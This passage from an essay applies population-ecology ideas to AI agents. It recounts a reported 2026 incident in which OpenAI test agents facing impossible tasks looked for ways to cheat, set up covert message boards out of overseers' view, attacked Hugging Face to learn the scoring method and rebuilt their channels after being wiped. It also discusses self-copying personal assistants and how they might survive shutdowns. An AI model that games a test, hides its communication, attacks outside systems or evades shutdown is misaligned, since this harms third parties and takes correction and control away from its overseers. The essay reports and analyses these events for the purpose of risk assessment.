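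Measuring the threshold would be hard, though. In the example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises success from 10% to 12.2%. Testers would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Going straight from 16 to 256 would need only about 270 attempts at each size, but 256 is more than halfway to the threshold. Because testers wouldn't know in advance where the threshold was, a step that large could overshoot it.

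Tests in a controlled environment also can't measure losses, which depend on defenders in the outside world, though they can measure how often agents succeed against test systems. Because a 10% change in losses moves the threshold so much, a laboratory should keep its deployments far below its best estimate of the threshold.

Whoever sets a limit must decide which agents to count. A company might run 10,000 agents in separate environments and regard them as 10,000 populations of one. If the agents find a way to communicate, they become one large population without anyone launching another agent. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

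### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. They wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that sometimes made mistakes, and focused on July 7 to 13.

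OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. The test makers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for others in a shared software store. One of them started the main message board late on July 8, and 53 agents posted on it within three hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

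About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began to grow quickly, over 90% joined.

The population grew by recruitment of agents that OpenAI had launched and was paying to run, and the number of recruits rose sharply when OpenAI launched more on July 10 and 11. The agents did not use Hugging Face's computers to start copies of themselves. The population therefore depended on OpenAI, much as the budgerigars on Tresco depended on people for food and shelter. The incident shows that a group of agents can grow quickly while somebody else supplies the members, but not that such a group could replace its own losses.

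The incident better supports the idea that agents achieve more together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But the investigators were unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By July 13, the group had not found a general way to fool the scoring system.

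The agents also showed signs of congestion. So many messages piled up that they created separate mailboxes, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some began signing their messages cryptographically. A group that can reorganise itself like this may lose less to congestion than a fixed curve implies.

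The threshold of 463 comes from illustrative numbers, so comparing the 1,200 agents with it would be a mistake. Nobody has estimated p, κ or μ for the agents on the board, but the record shows that their losses were far from constant.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think something external probably shut the agents down, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Losses like these resemble deaths from a flood more than a steady death rate. If one event can stop every agent, a group of 1,200 is little safer than a group of 12.

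The agents had been detected long before they were removed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. They decided the test did not need to stop. In the model, an agent that staff notice but leave running does not count as a loss.

On July 4, the agents used the software store so heavily that it broke down, and the security investigation that followed exposed them. This supports the objection that larger groups are easier to notice. Staff replaced the store on July 6, which also wiped an earlier message board. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the researchers who wiped the board didn't know it existed, and that agents had found another way to communicate within two days. OpenAI had removed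 one population but soon launched more agents of the same kind in similar conditions, much as settlers kept releasing starlings until some became established.

Outside defenders finally cut off the agents' access. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Like introduced species, the agents had escaped the controls at home and met new ones at their target.

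Agents continued to communicate after the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and took up the practice of signing messages. The messages had outlasted the agents that wrote them, much as seeds in the soil can outlast the plants that dropped them. The number of running agents could therefore fall to zero, and the next group would still have an advantage over the first.

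A podcast quoted in Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* went further, describing three secret AI "civilizations" that arose one after another at OpenAI over three months. Newport thinks stories about superintelligent AI escaping human control had primed commentators to see the incident this way. The word "civilization" suggests a society that can keep itself going, but these groups relied on OpenAI for every member. Even so, groups that form again after each removal are a serious problem for defenders.

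### A forecast of runaway personal agents

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers what would happen if OpenClaw assistants began copying themselves. OpenClaw is a free program that uses a language model to act as a personal assistant, and it became very popular in early 2026. Only a few small text files distinguish one assistant from another, so an assistant is far easier to copy than the model it runs on.

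One commenter on the post had earlier forecast that these agents could get out of control within weeks or months. In March the commenter withdrew the forecast, saying it was probably wrong because the agents were not yet autonomous enough, but added that they did not seem far from it.

Even if AI agents are easy to copy, their population may not grow, because several companies can stop each copy. A hosting company can shut down its server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and a payment company can block its payments. The post's author expected model providers to be especially effective, because only a few companies then offered models good enough for long tasks. The author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people.

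These limits become weaker as freely available models improve, because an agent that runs its own model doesn't need a provider's permission. Controlled tests have since shown that AI systems can copy themselves to other machines. Researchers quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, conclude that self-sustaining AI attacks are no longer only theoretical.

Even a successful shutdown may not last. The post gives the example of Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers that police from eight countries took down in 2021. Within a year it was spreading again.

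The withdrawn forecast overstated the near-term danger, but others were not alarmed enough. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post written in August, one of the three investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". Personal agents had to find their own money and computers, and in early 2026 they were not good at it. The agents at OpenAI had both from the start, so the first forecast's failure was no reason to expect their population to stay small.
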